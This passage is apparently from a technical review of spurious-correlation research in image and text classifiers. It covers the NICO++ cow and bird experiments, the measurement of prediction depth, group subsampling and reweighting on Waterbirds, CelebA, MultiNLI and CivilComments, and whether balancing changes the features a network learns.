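The photographs come from a dataset that Zhang, He and colleagues introduced in *NICO++* (2022). It has 80 categories, including animals, plants and vehicles, each shown in ten settings shared by all categories, such as grass and water, and ten specific to that category. The team searched the web for phrases such as "dog sitting on grass", downloaded more than a million images and kept the roughly 232,400 that two annotators approved. The photographs show animals in their original settings, whereas Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by pasting birds onto backgrounds. A bird on water may therefore also differ from a bird on grass in species, pose or distance from the camera.

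In the correlated training set, 90% of the images show a cow on grass or a bird on water. In the balanced set, all four combinations of animal and background are equally common. Murali and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each set for 30 passes through the data, using Adam with a base learning rate of 0.01, and chose the best version by early stopping. They tested both networks on a flipped test set. They also made a second correlated set, with dogs outdoors and lizards on rock, but did not train a network on a balanced version of it.

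| Task | Training set | Accuracy on flipped test set |
|---|---|---|
| Cows and birds | Correlated | 59.9% |
| Cows and birds | Balanced | 80.2% |
| Dogs and lizards | Correlated | 63.9% |

In the main text, Murali and colleagues report a test accuracy of 50% for the networks trained on correlated images, but their figure captions list the higher numbers shown here.

### What the accuracies show

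Balancing cut the error rate on the flipped test set from 40.1% to 19.8%. The problem would have been hard to notice from training accuracy, since the network trained on correlated images classified 97.2% of those images correctly.

The network trained on correlated images did not rely on the background alone, or it would have scored at most 10%. Murali and colleagues do not give the exact share of test images with the reversed pairing. If it was between 90% and 100%, the network correctly classified 55% to 60% of the cows on water and birds on grass, only a little better than guessing.

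The network did better on the minority images it had trained on. They made up 10% of the training set, and it misclassified 2.8% of the whole set. Even if every mistake was on a minority image, it got at least 72% of those images right. It may have memorised some of them, which would fit Sagawa and colleagues' account of large models.

However, networks normally lose some accuracy on new images. Even the network trained on balanced images misclassified 19.8% of the test images. Some of those mistakes are probably ordinary errors on unfamiliar photographs, and some may occur because the network still uses the background. Murali and colleagues do not report its accuracy on new photographs of cows on grass and birds on water, which would be needed to separate the two.

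The dog and lizard network had a training accuracy of 87.2%, slightly below the 90% it could have reached by identifying the background perfectly and ignoring the animal. If it did equally well on training images and new images from the same group, it would have been right on about 90% of images with the usual pairing and 61% to 64% of those with the reversed pairing. The background evidently mattered here too, but without a balanced version of the task, we can't know how much balancing would have helped.

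### How far the gain can be trusted

Murali and colleagues report no repeated runs for cows and birds. Chance in the choice of test images is unlikely to explain the gain. Even with only 100 test images, the standard error of the gain would be about 6 points, less than a third of the gain itself.

The random seed could matter more. In the stacked-image experiment, the standard deviation between seeds was 20 points for one combination and 3 points or less for the others. The 20-point gain for cows and birds comes from one network of each kind. It is convincing if results vary between seeds as little as they did for the stable combinations, but much less so if they vary as much as they did for the unstable one.

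The paper also doesn't give the sizes of the two training sets. Zhang and colleagues report at least 200 images for most of the common settings, which allows a rough estimate. Suppose each of the four groups had 200 training images available. The largest set with a 90% pairing would contain 200 cows on grass, 200 birds on water and 22 images from each minority group, or 444 in all. The largest balanced set would contain 800. If the experimenters had balanced the set of 444 by subsampling, they would have kept only 88 images.

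The balanced set could therefore have been much larger or much smaller than the correlated one. Some of the gain may have come from extra images if the balanced set was larger, whereas a smaller set would mean the network improved despite having fewer images to learn from. The code that Murali and colleagues published does not show which was the case. Its instructions list data files for the X-ray experiments and notebooks for the stacked images and Japanese characters, but nothing for cows and birds.

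Even if the two training sets were the same size, the balanced set would contain more varied examples of the minority groups. With 1,000 images in each set, balancing would raise the number of birds on grass from 50 to 250. If the birds on grass are mostly pigeons and thrushes and the birds on water are mostly ducks and gulls, the correlated set contains few land birds. A network trained on that set might misclassify a thrush partly because of the grass and partly because its training images included so few land birds.

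This hardly matters to someone who can collect new photographs, because a balanced collection corrects both problems. It matters more to someone with a fixed dataset, since neither reweighting nor subsampling adds new species of bird on grass. The cow and bird experiment is good evidence that a balanced collection can greatly improve accuracy when the pairing of animal and background changes, but it does not test whether reweighting or subsampling an existing collection would do as well.

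### The depth histograms

Murali and colleagues plotted a histogram of prediction depths for each network. The histogram for the network trained on correlated images peaks at layer 1, as does the one for the dogs and lizards network. For the network trained on balanced images, the peaks and the mean lie at later layers. The plots mark the mean with a dotted line, but the text does not give its value, although it does give the means for the patch and the drains. The researchers also mention training VGG16 networks on these photographs, but the only network named in the histogram captions is ResNet-18.

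They conclude that the second network relies less on the background. Their definition of a harmful cue predicts this result, since breaking the link between background and animal made the task harder by their measure.

Grad-CAM images of layer 1 seem to support this conclusion, since they highlight mainly the background in the network trained on correlated images. Murali and colleagues describe no such images for the network trained on balanced photographs, so there is nothing to compare them with.

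The Grad-CAM images also do not show what determines the network's final answer. To apply the method to layer 1, the researchers replaced the network's output with a smoothed version of the nearest-neighbour vote:

score = (sum of exp(−d / s) over neighbours labelled 1) / (sum of exp(−d / s) over all neighbours)

Here d is the distance between the image and a neighbour in that layer's representation, and s is the median of those distances. The score is the share of the vote for one of the two classes, with closer neighbours counting for more. A highlighted patch of grass therefore means the grass strongly affects the vote at layer 1. Later layers might still use the animal's shape to reach a different answer.

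### Depth can change without the network changing

There is another possible explanation for the higher depths. What follows is reasoning about the method, not an experimental result.

The neighbours that vote on an image come from the training set. Suppose the early layers respond mainly to colour and texture, so that the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a cow on grass all show grass. In a correlated set of 1,000 images, 450 of the 500 pictures with grass show cows, so on average nine of the ten neighbours vote "cow". In a balanced set of the same size, only 250 of the 500 do, so the average vote is five to five. If the network's final answer is "cow", the early probe almost always agrees with it in the correlated set but agrees only by chance in the balanced set, even if the network has exactly the same weights in both cases.

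The table below follows two photographs through an invented five-layer network with fixed weights, which classifies both correctly. At the input and the first two layers, all ten neighbours share the photograph's background, whatever animal they show. At layer 3, eight share the background and the other two are cows. At layer 4, four share the background and six are cows, and at layer 5 all ten are cows. The numbers in the table are the average votes for "cow", and a probe needs at least six of these votes to agree with the network.

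| Photograph | Neighbours taken from | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Correlated set | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Cow on grass | Balanced set | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| Cow on water | Correlated set | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 10 | 4 |
| Cow on water | Balanced set | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 3 |

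Pictures of birds would give the same depths. In the correlated set, 90% of the images have depth 0 and 10% have depth 4, so the mean is 0.4. In the balanced set, every image has depth 3, so the mean is 2.6 layers higher, although the network is the same.

More than half of this rise comes from measuring a different set of images. Minority images have a high depth when their neighbours come from the correlated set, and the balanced set contains five times as many minority images. Measuring the balanced images with neighbours from the correlated set would give half the images a depth of 0 and half a depth of 4, for a mean of 2. Taking the neighbours from the balanced set as well would raise the mean to 3.

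Both effects could be present in the cow and bird histograms. Murali and colleagues write that the histograms show the training data, so the two networks were probably measured on different mixtures of images. However, the instructions for their code, which cover the X-ray experiments, call for a file of test images at this step. They also require the set that supplies the neighbours to contain the same number of examples from each class. Balancing the classes would not remove the problem, because a set with as many cows as birds can still have nine cows for every bird on grass.

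Even if similar backgrounds are enough to produce the right vote, the peak can fall at layer 1 rather than at the raw input, because raw pixels are a poor way to match backgrounds. Two pictures of the same meadow can differ at almost every point. A convolutional layer responds to local colours and textures, and it may do this well enough with random weights. A peak at layer 1 could therefore occur whether the first layer has learned to detect grass or has learned nothing.

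Murali and colleagues plotted depths for untrained networks, but on X-rays, where the tasks were to detect a pneumothorax and predict the patient's age. Most images had an undefined depth, and the researchers could not interpret the pattern in the rest. So in those tasks, neighbours from the training set did not produce low depths by themselves. The cow and bird photographs could give a different result, because grass and water differ in colour over large parts of the image, while a chest drain is a thin tube that even a small trained network had trouble detecting.

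The histograms can still serve as a warning. If nearest neighbours at layer 1 can already predict most of the labels, the dataset contains an easy cue, which is worth knowing before training a network on it. Murali and colleagues also define a harmful cue by comparing the difficulty of two datasets, so it is reasonable for the measure to depend on the data. The problem arises only when the histograms are used as evidence of what the network has learned.

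### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most useful control would be to measure both networks on the same balanced test images, with neighbours from the same balanced set. Neither network should have trained on any of these images, because Baldock and colleagues found that an image's depth can differ greatly depending on whether it was in the training set. Two networks with identical weights would then give each image the same depth.

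The experimenters would also need to make a small change to how the neighbours vote. If a network uses only the background, a cow on grass would have five cows and five birds among its ten neighbours, and the vote would tie even at the last layer. The experimenters could solve this by letting each neighbour vote with the label that the network assigns to it. The network that uses only the background labels all ten neighbours as cows, so the vote would be unanimous from the start and the depth would be 0. The invented network in the table recognises the animals, so its neighbours would still split five to five in the early layers, and its depth would be 3. The difference in depth would then reflect the difference between the networks.

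An untrained network would provide a check on the original histograms. If its depths also peaked at layer 1 when the neighbours came from the correlated set, the peak would not be evidence of anything learned in training. Baldock and colleagues made a similar comparison after training VGG16 with different methods to tell horses from deer, comparing nearest-neighbour probes in each trained network with probes in a freshly initialised one. With one method, the probes were only marginally more accurate than in the untrained network, and the training images formed accurate clusters only in the last layers.

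Using training sets of equal size and training with several seeds on each would make the comparisons of both accuracy and prediction depth more reliable. Tsoy later compared clean and skewed training with training set size held fixed, but did not measure prediction depth.

No later study appears to have run all these controls on correlated and balanced versions of the same task. The 2024 comparison by Boland, Goatman and colleagues came close because it used the same test images for both networks. But one network had trained without the cue, and neither had trained on a set where the cue was present but balanced.

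The later X-ray study by Boland and colleagues meets more of the conditions, although it measures the confidence of linear probes instead of prediction depth. The researchers trained two ResNet-18 networks to detect a pneumothorax in nearly identical sets of X-rays, each split evenly between patients with and without one. In one set, an artificial cue matched the diagnosis in every image. They tested both networks on the same held-out X-rays, in which the cue was equally common among sick and healthy patients, and repeated the experiment five times, dividing the training data differently each time.

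When the cue was faint noise, the network detected every sick patient whose image contained the noise and missed every sick patient whose image did not. For the network trained on clean images, the detection rates of the two groups differed by only 13 percentage points. Probes in the earliest layers were also much more confident for the network trained with the noise. Different test images cannot explain that result, and chance is unlikely to, given five runs.

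But the probes might explain it. Boland and colleagues fitted them separately for each network after training. If they used each network's own training images, one network's early probes learned from X-rays that showed disease whenever they contained noise. Such a probe could become confident by detecting the noise, even if the layer below it had learned nothing about noise in training. The neighbours of the cow on grass present the same problem, and the remedy is again to use one set of images in which the cue is balanced, this time for fitting both sets of probes.

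For cows and birds, the higher depths are weak evidence that balancing moved the network's decision to later layers. The gain on the flipped test set does not depend on neighbours or probes, so it would still hold even if the shift in depth came entirely from how the researchers measured depth.

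## Waterbirds, CelebA and two text benchmarks: what balancing does for accuracy

The cow and bird experiment did not test whether subsampling or reweighting a fixed dataset gives the same benefit. Idrissi and colleagues compared both approaches with more complicated methods on four public datasets. On three of the four, balancing the groups did about as well as the best of those methods.

### Four datasets and seven methods

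The four datasets are Waterbirds, CelebA and two text benchmarks, MultiNLI and CivilComments. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it (entailment) or does neither. The cue is a negation word ("no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing") in the second sentence. Contradictions make up 76% of the pairs with such a word and 30% of the pairs without one. CivilComments contains comments from online forums, and the task is to recognise the toxic ones. The cue is a mention of a religion, race, gender or other identity. About 16% of the comments with such a mention are toxic, compared with 8% of the others.

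Group subsampling discards most of the data in all four cases.

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Kept by group subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | Waterbirds on land, 56 | 224 (4.7%) |
| CelebA | 162,770 | Blond men, 1,387 | 5,548 (3.4%) |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | Entailments with a negation, 1,521 | 9,126 (4.4%) |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | Toxic comments without an identity, 12,731 | 50,924 (18.9%) |

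The researchers compared standard training with subsampling and reweighting, each applied once to groups and once to classes. They also included two methods from earlier work, Just Train Twice and group DRO.

Just Train Twice does not need group labels for training. It trains a network briefly, collects the training examples it misclassifies, and trains a second network on data in which those examples appear many times. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the highest group loss instead of the average loss over all examples. In practice it gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high losses as training proceeds, and minimises the weighted sum of the group losses.

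The networks were a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet photographs and the language model BERT, already trained on books and Wikipedia. For each method and dataset, Idrissi and colleagues drew 50 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They ran each combination five times, then chose the settings and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set in per cent, with standard deviations.

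| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 |

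Group DRO has the highest average, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets it averages 81.3%, compared with 82.2% for group subsampling. The three methods that use group labels did not differ significantly on any dataset except MultiNLI. Subsampling was also faster, with a median of 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO.

Among the methods that use no group labels in training, class reweighting did best, averaging 76.2%. Its gain over standard training was about half the gain from balancing groups. Just Train Twice averaged 74.1%, hardly more than standard training, and class subsampling averaged 69.6%.

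### Why MultiNLI is different

On MultiNLI, group subsampling improved on standard training by only 1.3 points, while group DRO improved on it by more than 10. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is because the cue is mild. Only 7% of the training pairs contain one of the four negation words, so a network has to learn other features to classify the rest. Removing the correlation therefore helps only a little, and the loss of training data cancels much of that gain. Group DRO can adjust each group's weight according to its loss.

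The amount of discarded data can't be the whole explanation, because subsampling keeps a smaller share of CelebA than of MultiNLI, yet it gained almost 6 points on CelebA. The difficulty of the task probably matters too. A pretrained image network may learn to recognise blond hair from 5,548 photographs, but 9,126 sentence pairs are few for learning when one sentence contradicts another. The researchers did not test this, for example by shrinking MultiNLI without changing its spurious correlation.

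### Group labels for choosing a model

All the figures above depend on a validation set labelled for the cue. When Idrissi and colleagues instead chose the settings with the highest average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell for every method, by 10.4 points for group subsampling, 14.9 for group DRO, 15.6 for standard training, 17.2 for group reweighting and 24.4 for class subsampling.

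Across the four datasets, standard training with a labelled validation set averaged 73.5%, whereas group subsampling without one averaged 68.4%. On these figures, someone who can record the cue in only the training set or the validation set would do better to choose the validation set, which is usually smaller as well. This may not hold for each dataset.

### How discarding data can beat reweighting it

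Subsampling does as well as reweighting or better, which is surprising because both remove the correlation and only reweighting keeps all the data. Idrissi and colleagues illustrate one reason with a small artificial problem adapted from Sagawa and colleagues.

Each example has a label of +1 or −1. Its input contains a core number scattered closely around the label, a cue number scattered around a value that has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, and 1,200 numbers of noise. If the cue's two values are equally common, it matches the label in 90% of examples. A classifier that used only the sign of the core number would make about one mistake in 100 billion examples. But the researchers multiply the cue by 4 and the noise by 20. Changing a weight affects the output more when the number it multiplies is larger, so the model learns the cue much faster than the core number.

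With standard training, the model follows the cue and memorises the minority examples, as in Sagawa and colleagues' version. It can correct a misclassified training example by adding a small multiple of that example's 1,200 noise numbers to its weights. This changes every example's score in proportion to the dot product of that example's noise and the added noise. With these settings, the dot product of a noise list with itself is about 10,800, while its dot product with another example's list is typically around 300 in either direction. The change therefore corrects the one example and barely affects the others. A new minority example has new noise, so the model still follows the cue to the wrong answer.

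After subsampling, the cue matches the label only half the time, so using it no longer lowers the loss, and the model learns the core number instead. Reweighting also works at first, but worst-group accuracy falls again as training continues. The model trains repeatedly on the same few minority examples and eventually memorises them. They then add almost nothing to the loss, however large their weights, and the cue still lowers the loss on the other examples.

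Simple models allow a more exact argument. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, logistic regression without regularisation converges to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Only the positions of those examples matter, so reweighting does not change the boundary that training eventually reaches. Subsampling can shift it by removing some of the nearest examples.

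Nobody has proved the same for deep networks, but the experiments are consistent with it. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for group subsampling.

Stopping early also makes reweighting more like subsampling. If the training procedure draws k times from a group of N examples, with replacement, it will have seen on average

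N · (1 − (1 − 1/N)^k)

different ones. Idrissi and colleagues state that on CelebA the network sees only 44% of the majority examples in three passes. If a pass consists of as many draws as there are images, though, the formula gives 44% after one pass and more than 80% after three. The resemblance is real for very short training but fades quickly.

### The argument from tails

In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) give a geometric explanation that does not rely on memorisation. It also concerns maximum-margin classifiers and starts from the fact that a large sample usually contains more extreme values than a small one.

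In a simple example, two classes differ in a single number. One has 10,000 examples centred at −5 and the other has 100 centred at +5, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The large class's highest example will typically lie about 3.85 above its centre, at −1.15, while the rare class's lowest will lie only about 2.51 below its centre, at 2.49. The maximum-margin boundary falls halfway between these two points, at 0.67, which is too close to the rare class, so new examples of that class are more likely to fall on the wrong side. If the experimenter cuts the large class to 100 examples, the extremes of both classes typically lie equally far from their centres and the boundary returns to about 0.

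This depends on the distribution having tails. In a uniform distribution with the same standard deviation, no value lies more than 1.73 from the centre, and 100 examples already come close to that limit, so the boundary would be at about 0.02 even without subsampling.

In the version with four groups, each example has a core coordinate centred at +μ or −μ and a cue coordinate centred at +ψ or −ψ. All four groups have the same shape, but the majority groups contain more examples and so extend further towards the boundary. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that if they extend further than the minority groups by at least 2ψ, plus an allowance for chance, the minority examples do not affect the result. As the data grow, the classifier converges to the one that would be learned without the minority groups, which weights the core feature and the cue in the ratio μ to ψ. The best classifier for the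 worst group would give the cue no weight. Subsampling makes all the groups extend equally far and so lowers the worst-group error. With uniform data, standard training finds the right classifier without subsampling.

According to the paper's abstract, heavy tails cause the effect, but the theorems cover distributions such as the normal, which extreme value theory classes as light-tailed. They do not cover the heavy-tailed class. The condition is also harder to meet for a strong cue than for a weak one, because a large ψ requires a large difference in reach.

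The assumption that all groups have the same shape is doubtful for real networks. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned networks on class-balanced data, then measured how widely the inputs to the last layer varied within each group. Along the direction of greatest variation, minority groups almost always varied more than the majority group of the same class. A more scattered minority group would extend further for its size, which would offset part of the effect.

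Chaudhuri and colleagues also refitted only the last layer of a trained ResNet-50 on a balanced subsample. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The results were nearly the same when they first reduced that layer's 2,048 inputs to four, with accuracy rising from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. A classifier with four inputs can hardly memorise individual images, so memorisation in the last layer is unlikely to be the only reason that subsampling works. However, the earlier layers had trained on the correlated images and may have memorised some of them.

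### Long training on balanced classes

Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to help decide when to stop training. LaBonte and colleagues balanced only the classes and did without such careful tuning. They trained each network until its training loss was close to zero, which on CelebA took about three times as many steps as usual. They used ConvNeXt-V2, a convolutional image network, for Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT for CivilComments.

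On CelebA and CivilComments, class upsampling and class upweighting raised worst-group accuracy early in training, but the gain then collapsed, and by the end the networks did no better than those trained on unbalanced classes. The researchers attribute this to overfitting on the minority group within the smaller class. In CelebA, non-blond people outnumber blond people 5.7 to 1, so class upsampling shows the network each blond man 5.7 times as often as each non-blond person. Over a long run, the network can memorise all 1,387 photographs of blond men. Waterbirds, where the ratio is 3.3, did not show the same collapse.

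Class subsampling repeats no examples. It worked best on CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%, but hurt performance on Waterbirds because it leaves so few landbirds on water. Idrissi and colleagues had advised against class subsampling altogether, but the CelebA result suggests that this advice was too broad.

Their remedy, mixture balancing, combines the two procedures. The experimenter first discards examples from the larger class until it is perhaps two or three times the size of the smaller one, then upsamples the smaller class to make up the difference. On Waterbirds with a ratio of 2 to 1, this keeps all 1,113 waterbirds and 2,226 of the 3,682 landbirds. On average, about 111 landbirds on water remain, compared with 56 under full class subsampling. Each waterbird is then sampled twice as often as each landbird, compared with 3.3 times as often under upsampling alone.

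Mixture balancing gave the best results on Waterbirds (81.1% at a 2:1 ratio) and CivilComments (77.6% at 3:1). On CelebA it reduced the collapse but did not beat subsampling.

The researchers also found a way to choose between these options without group labels. On all three datasets, the option with the highest worst-class accuracy also had the highest worst-group accuracy. This is more encouraging than the large drops Idrissi and colleagues found when selecting by average accuracy, though choosing a balancing method is easier than choosing among 50 combinations of settings.

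A network's ability to memorise its training data does not by itself determine its accuracy on minority groups. LaBonte and colleagues tested pretrained networks with between 3.4 million and 101 million parameters and found that larger ones, which can memorise more, generally did better on these groups when the classes were suitably balanced. On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy kept improving well beyond the size at which the network could fit every training example. With unbalanced classes or an unsuitable balancing method, larger networks did no better or did worse.

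### Removing a few chosen examples

Subsampling discards examples at random. In 2025, researchers tested whether removing a few harmful ones is enough. They began by drawing a line through 100 images of one CIFAR10 class, 2% of that class, then counted how often the network mistook images of another class for the first when those images contained the line.

The result depended almost entirely on which 100 images they chose. They ranked the images by difficulty, using the error of a network early in its training on clean data. The network misclassified nearly all the test images with a line when the line was in the 100 hardest images, and almost none when it was in the 100 easiest. They found a similar result on MultiNLI when they added the word "never" to 100 contradictions. Worst-group accuracy was 67.4% without the added word, 55.2% with it in the easiest examples, and 1.0% with it in the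 hardest.

A plausible reason is that the network gains little from a cue in an example it can already classify by the core feature. When the core feature is hard to make out, using the cue is an easy way to reduce the loss. If so, removing the hard examples that contain the cue should help most. In a test with training photographs of men and women, where glasses appeared only on men, removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, while removing up to 97% of them, starting with the easiest, did not.

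How to find the harmful examples depends on how strong the spurious cue is. If the cue is weak, the experimenter can remove the hardest examples in each class without knowing which ones contain it. If the cue is strong, as in Waterbirds, examples with the cue become easy for the network, and the hardest examples are mostly from the minority groups. Removing those would strengthen the spurious correlation, so the method needs group labels to remove hard examples only from the groups that contain the cue.

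With group labels, pruning raised worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI, where random subsampling had achieved little. The pruning and subsampling experiments used different training settings, but they suggest that it matters which examples an experimenter discards as well as how many.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) also select a subset of the training data, guided by memorisation. They do so partly because group labels are usually unknown.

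### Balancing on inferred groups

Another way to handle missing group labels is to guess the groups and then balance them. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, does this in four steps, using a blur filter. The idea is that a network classifies majority images by a rule they all share but memorises minority images one by one, so blurring changes its predictions on minority images more easily.

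1. Train a network on the correlated images in the standard way until training has converged.
2. Blur every training image and check whether the network's answer changes.
3. Divide each class into the images whose answer changed and those whose answer did not, which gives four inferred groups for two classes.
4. Train a new network from the original starting weights, drawing equally often from each inferred group.

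On Waterbirds, blurring changed the answer for about 70% of the images in both minority groups, but for only 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. Most of the flagged images (293 of 462) were still false alarms because the majority groups are much larger.

Balancing on these inferred groups raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for balancing on the true groups. It achieved most of the gain even though it did not remove the correlation completely. Based on the published rates, about 26% of the waterbirds drawn in the second round of training would be on land, and about 18% of the landbirds would be on water. The background would therefore still predict the label 78% of the time, down from 95%.

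This result is preliminary because it comes from one dataset and one random seed, and Kumar did not test other strengths of blur. The low starting point also makes the gain look large. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% on Waterbirds with standard training, more than the 80.8% Kumar reached with inferred groups. However, they used group labels to choose their settings, while Kumar's procedure uses no group labels at any stage.

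Baselines and reported gains both differ widely across this literature. On Waterbirds, standard training scored 85.5% for Idrissi and colleagues, 63% for Chaudhuri and colleagues and 57.3% for Kumar. Their best results with the true groups were 89.1%, 88% and 85.8%. The gain from balancing ranges from less than 4 points to more than 28, mostly because the baselines differ. Accuracy after balancing varies less, so it is a better guide to what to expect.

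### When the minority groups are tiny

Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods under much harsher conditions. Except for one naturally small medical dataset, they used 800 training images and 200 validation images, with as few as 8 training images and 2 validation images in a minority group. They trained each ResNet-18 from random weights on correlated images and then tried to correct it. The table averages their results over nine versions of five datasets, using the runs where methods that need group labels had the true labels.

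| Method | Mean accuracy over the four groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 84.1% | 63.4% |

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC look for a direction in a layer's representation that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for being sensitive to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation uses an image generator to alter each picture just enough to change the network's answer. A teacher then judges whether the altered picture shows the other class. If it doesn't, the alteration probably changed only the cue, and the altered picture goes into the training set with its original label.

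The winning method also balances the data, because most of the images it adds belong to the minority groups. When a group has only eight images, making new ones seems to help more than reusing the old ones. But the comparison favours this method, because its teacher network was trained on unbiased data that the other methods did not have. Bender also helped to develop the method.

Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse images from the original training set. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of them correctly, so there was almost no loss to learn from. The study did not test group subsampling or reweighting from the start of training, so its ranking is weak evidence of how they would have performed.

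Model selection is hard when a group has only two validation images, because accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender found that the settings with the best validation results were sometimes poor choices for the test set. Reliable group labels would not solve this, because there would still be only two images.

### The cost in average accuracy

Balancing usually makes a network slightly worse on the majority groups, since it can no longer rely on the cue as much. Whether average accuracy falls depends on how common the minority groups are where the network is used. Kumar reports accuracy for each group on Waterbirds, so the average can be calculated with the minority groups either rare or common.

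| | Standard training | Balanced on inferred groups | Balanced on true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |
| Average on the test set | 85.8% | 88.9% | 92.3% |
| Average with groups weighted as in training | 97.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% |

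Balancing on the true groups raises average accuracy by 6.5 points on the test set, where half of each kind of bird is on the unusual background. The same network loses 1.7 points on data distributed like the training set, so reporting only the test-set average can make balancing appear to have no downside.

Average accuracy fell more in some other experiments. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that it fell from 95% to 91% on CelebA, while worst-group accuracy rose by 47 points. In the pruning experiments, average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 92.5%, with the groups weighted as in training. On MultiNLI it fell by less than 2 points.

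Kumar's figures also give a rough break-even point. Balancing on the true groups lowers accuracy by about 2.6 points on the majority images and raises it by about 15.8 points on the minority images, if the mix of birds within each set stays as it was in training. The balanced network is therefore more accurate overall when more than about 14% of the images it classifies show a bird on the unusual background.

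## Waterbirds at three strengths of correlation: which features the network learns

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that pair the same birds with different backgrounds, to see whether balancing the data gives a network better features or only changes how it uses them. When the background was removed, the networks trained on correlated images recognised the birds almost as well as the one trained on balanced images.

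### The same birds on different backgrounds

The researchers started with the usual version of Waterbirds, in which background and bird match 95% of the time. To make a balanced version, they replaced the backgrounds in about 45% of the images, so that background and bird matched only half the time. This kept the same birds and the same number of images, which avoids two of the uncertainties in the cow and bird experiment. They made a perfectly correlated version by deleting the images in which background and bird didn't match, and a fourth version by putting every bird on plain grey.

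They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on each version. They also reversed the task, training networks to classify the background with the bird as the cue. The table gives worst-group accuracy on ordinary balanced test images and on the same images with the cue removed.

| Training set | Naming the bird: ordinary images | Naming the bird: background removed | Naming the background: ordinary images | Naming the background: bird removed |
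|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (50%) | 91.9% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| 95% correlation | 73.8% | 93.7% | 77.4% | 93.1% |
| 100% correlation | 38.4% | 94.0% | 36.1% | 92.7% |
| No cue in the images | 75.2% | 95.5% | 91.8% | 92.4% |

On ordinary images, the balanced network scores more than 53 points higher than the network trained with a perfect correlation. Without backgrounds, the gap is less than one point, which could easily be chance. Removing the background would not have helped the correlated network if it had failed to learn what a waterbird looks like. Balancing seems to have mainly changed how much the background could override the bird in the network's predictions.

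Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network trained on Waterbirds gave a whole image a score roughly equal to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which suggests how this happens. Suppose a positive score means "waterbird", and a gull contributes +2 while a forest contributes −3. The total is −1, so the network calls the gull a landbird. On a grey background, the gull's +2 is enough for the right answer. If balanced training shrank the forest's contribution to −0.5, the total would be +1.5, even with no change in how the network scores gulls.

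The bottom row complicates this account. The network trained on grey backgrounds could not have learned any link between forests and landbirds, yet it scored only 75.2% on ordinary images, about the same as the network trained with a 95% correlation. Unfamiliar backgrounds evidently reduce accuracy when a network hasn't been trained to ignore them. Balanced training provides that training and also removes the benefit of using backgrounds to predict the label, and the drop from 91.9% to 73.8% alone doesn't show how much each effect contributes.

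The results on the reversed task also fit poorly with Murali and colleagues' premise that a cue does harm only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. Birds and backgrounds did about equal damage when used as the cue, yet they cannot each be easier than the other. Pretraining may be the reason, since a network pretrained on ImageNet probably represents both before it sees any Waterbirds images.

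### Present, readable and used

Saying that a network has learned a feature can mean several things. The feature is present in a layer if some function, however complicated, could recover it from the layer's representation. It is linearly readable if a linear classifier can recover it. The network uses the feature if changing it in the input changes the network's output.

A layer can contain a feature that no linear classifier can read from it. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's two-layer model, the label depends on whether two numbers are equal. A layer that passes on both numbers unchanged contains enough information to determine the label, but a linear classifier can't extract it. The network may also ignore a feature that is linearly readable, for example if one layer represents the background perfectly and the next gives it a weight of zero.

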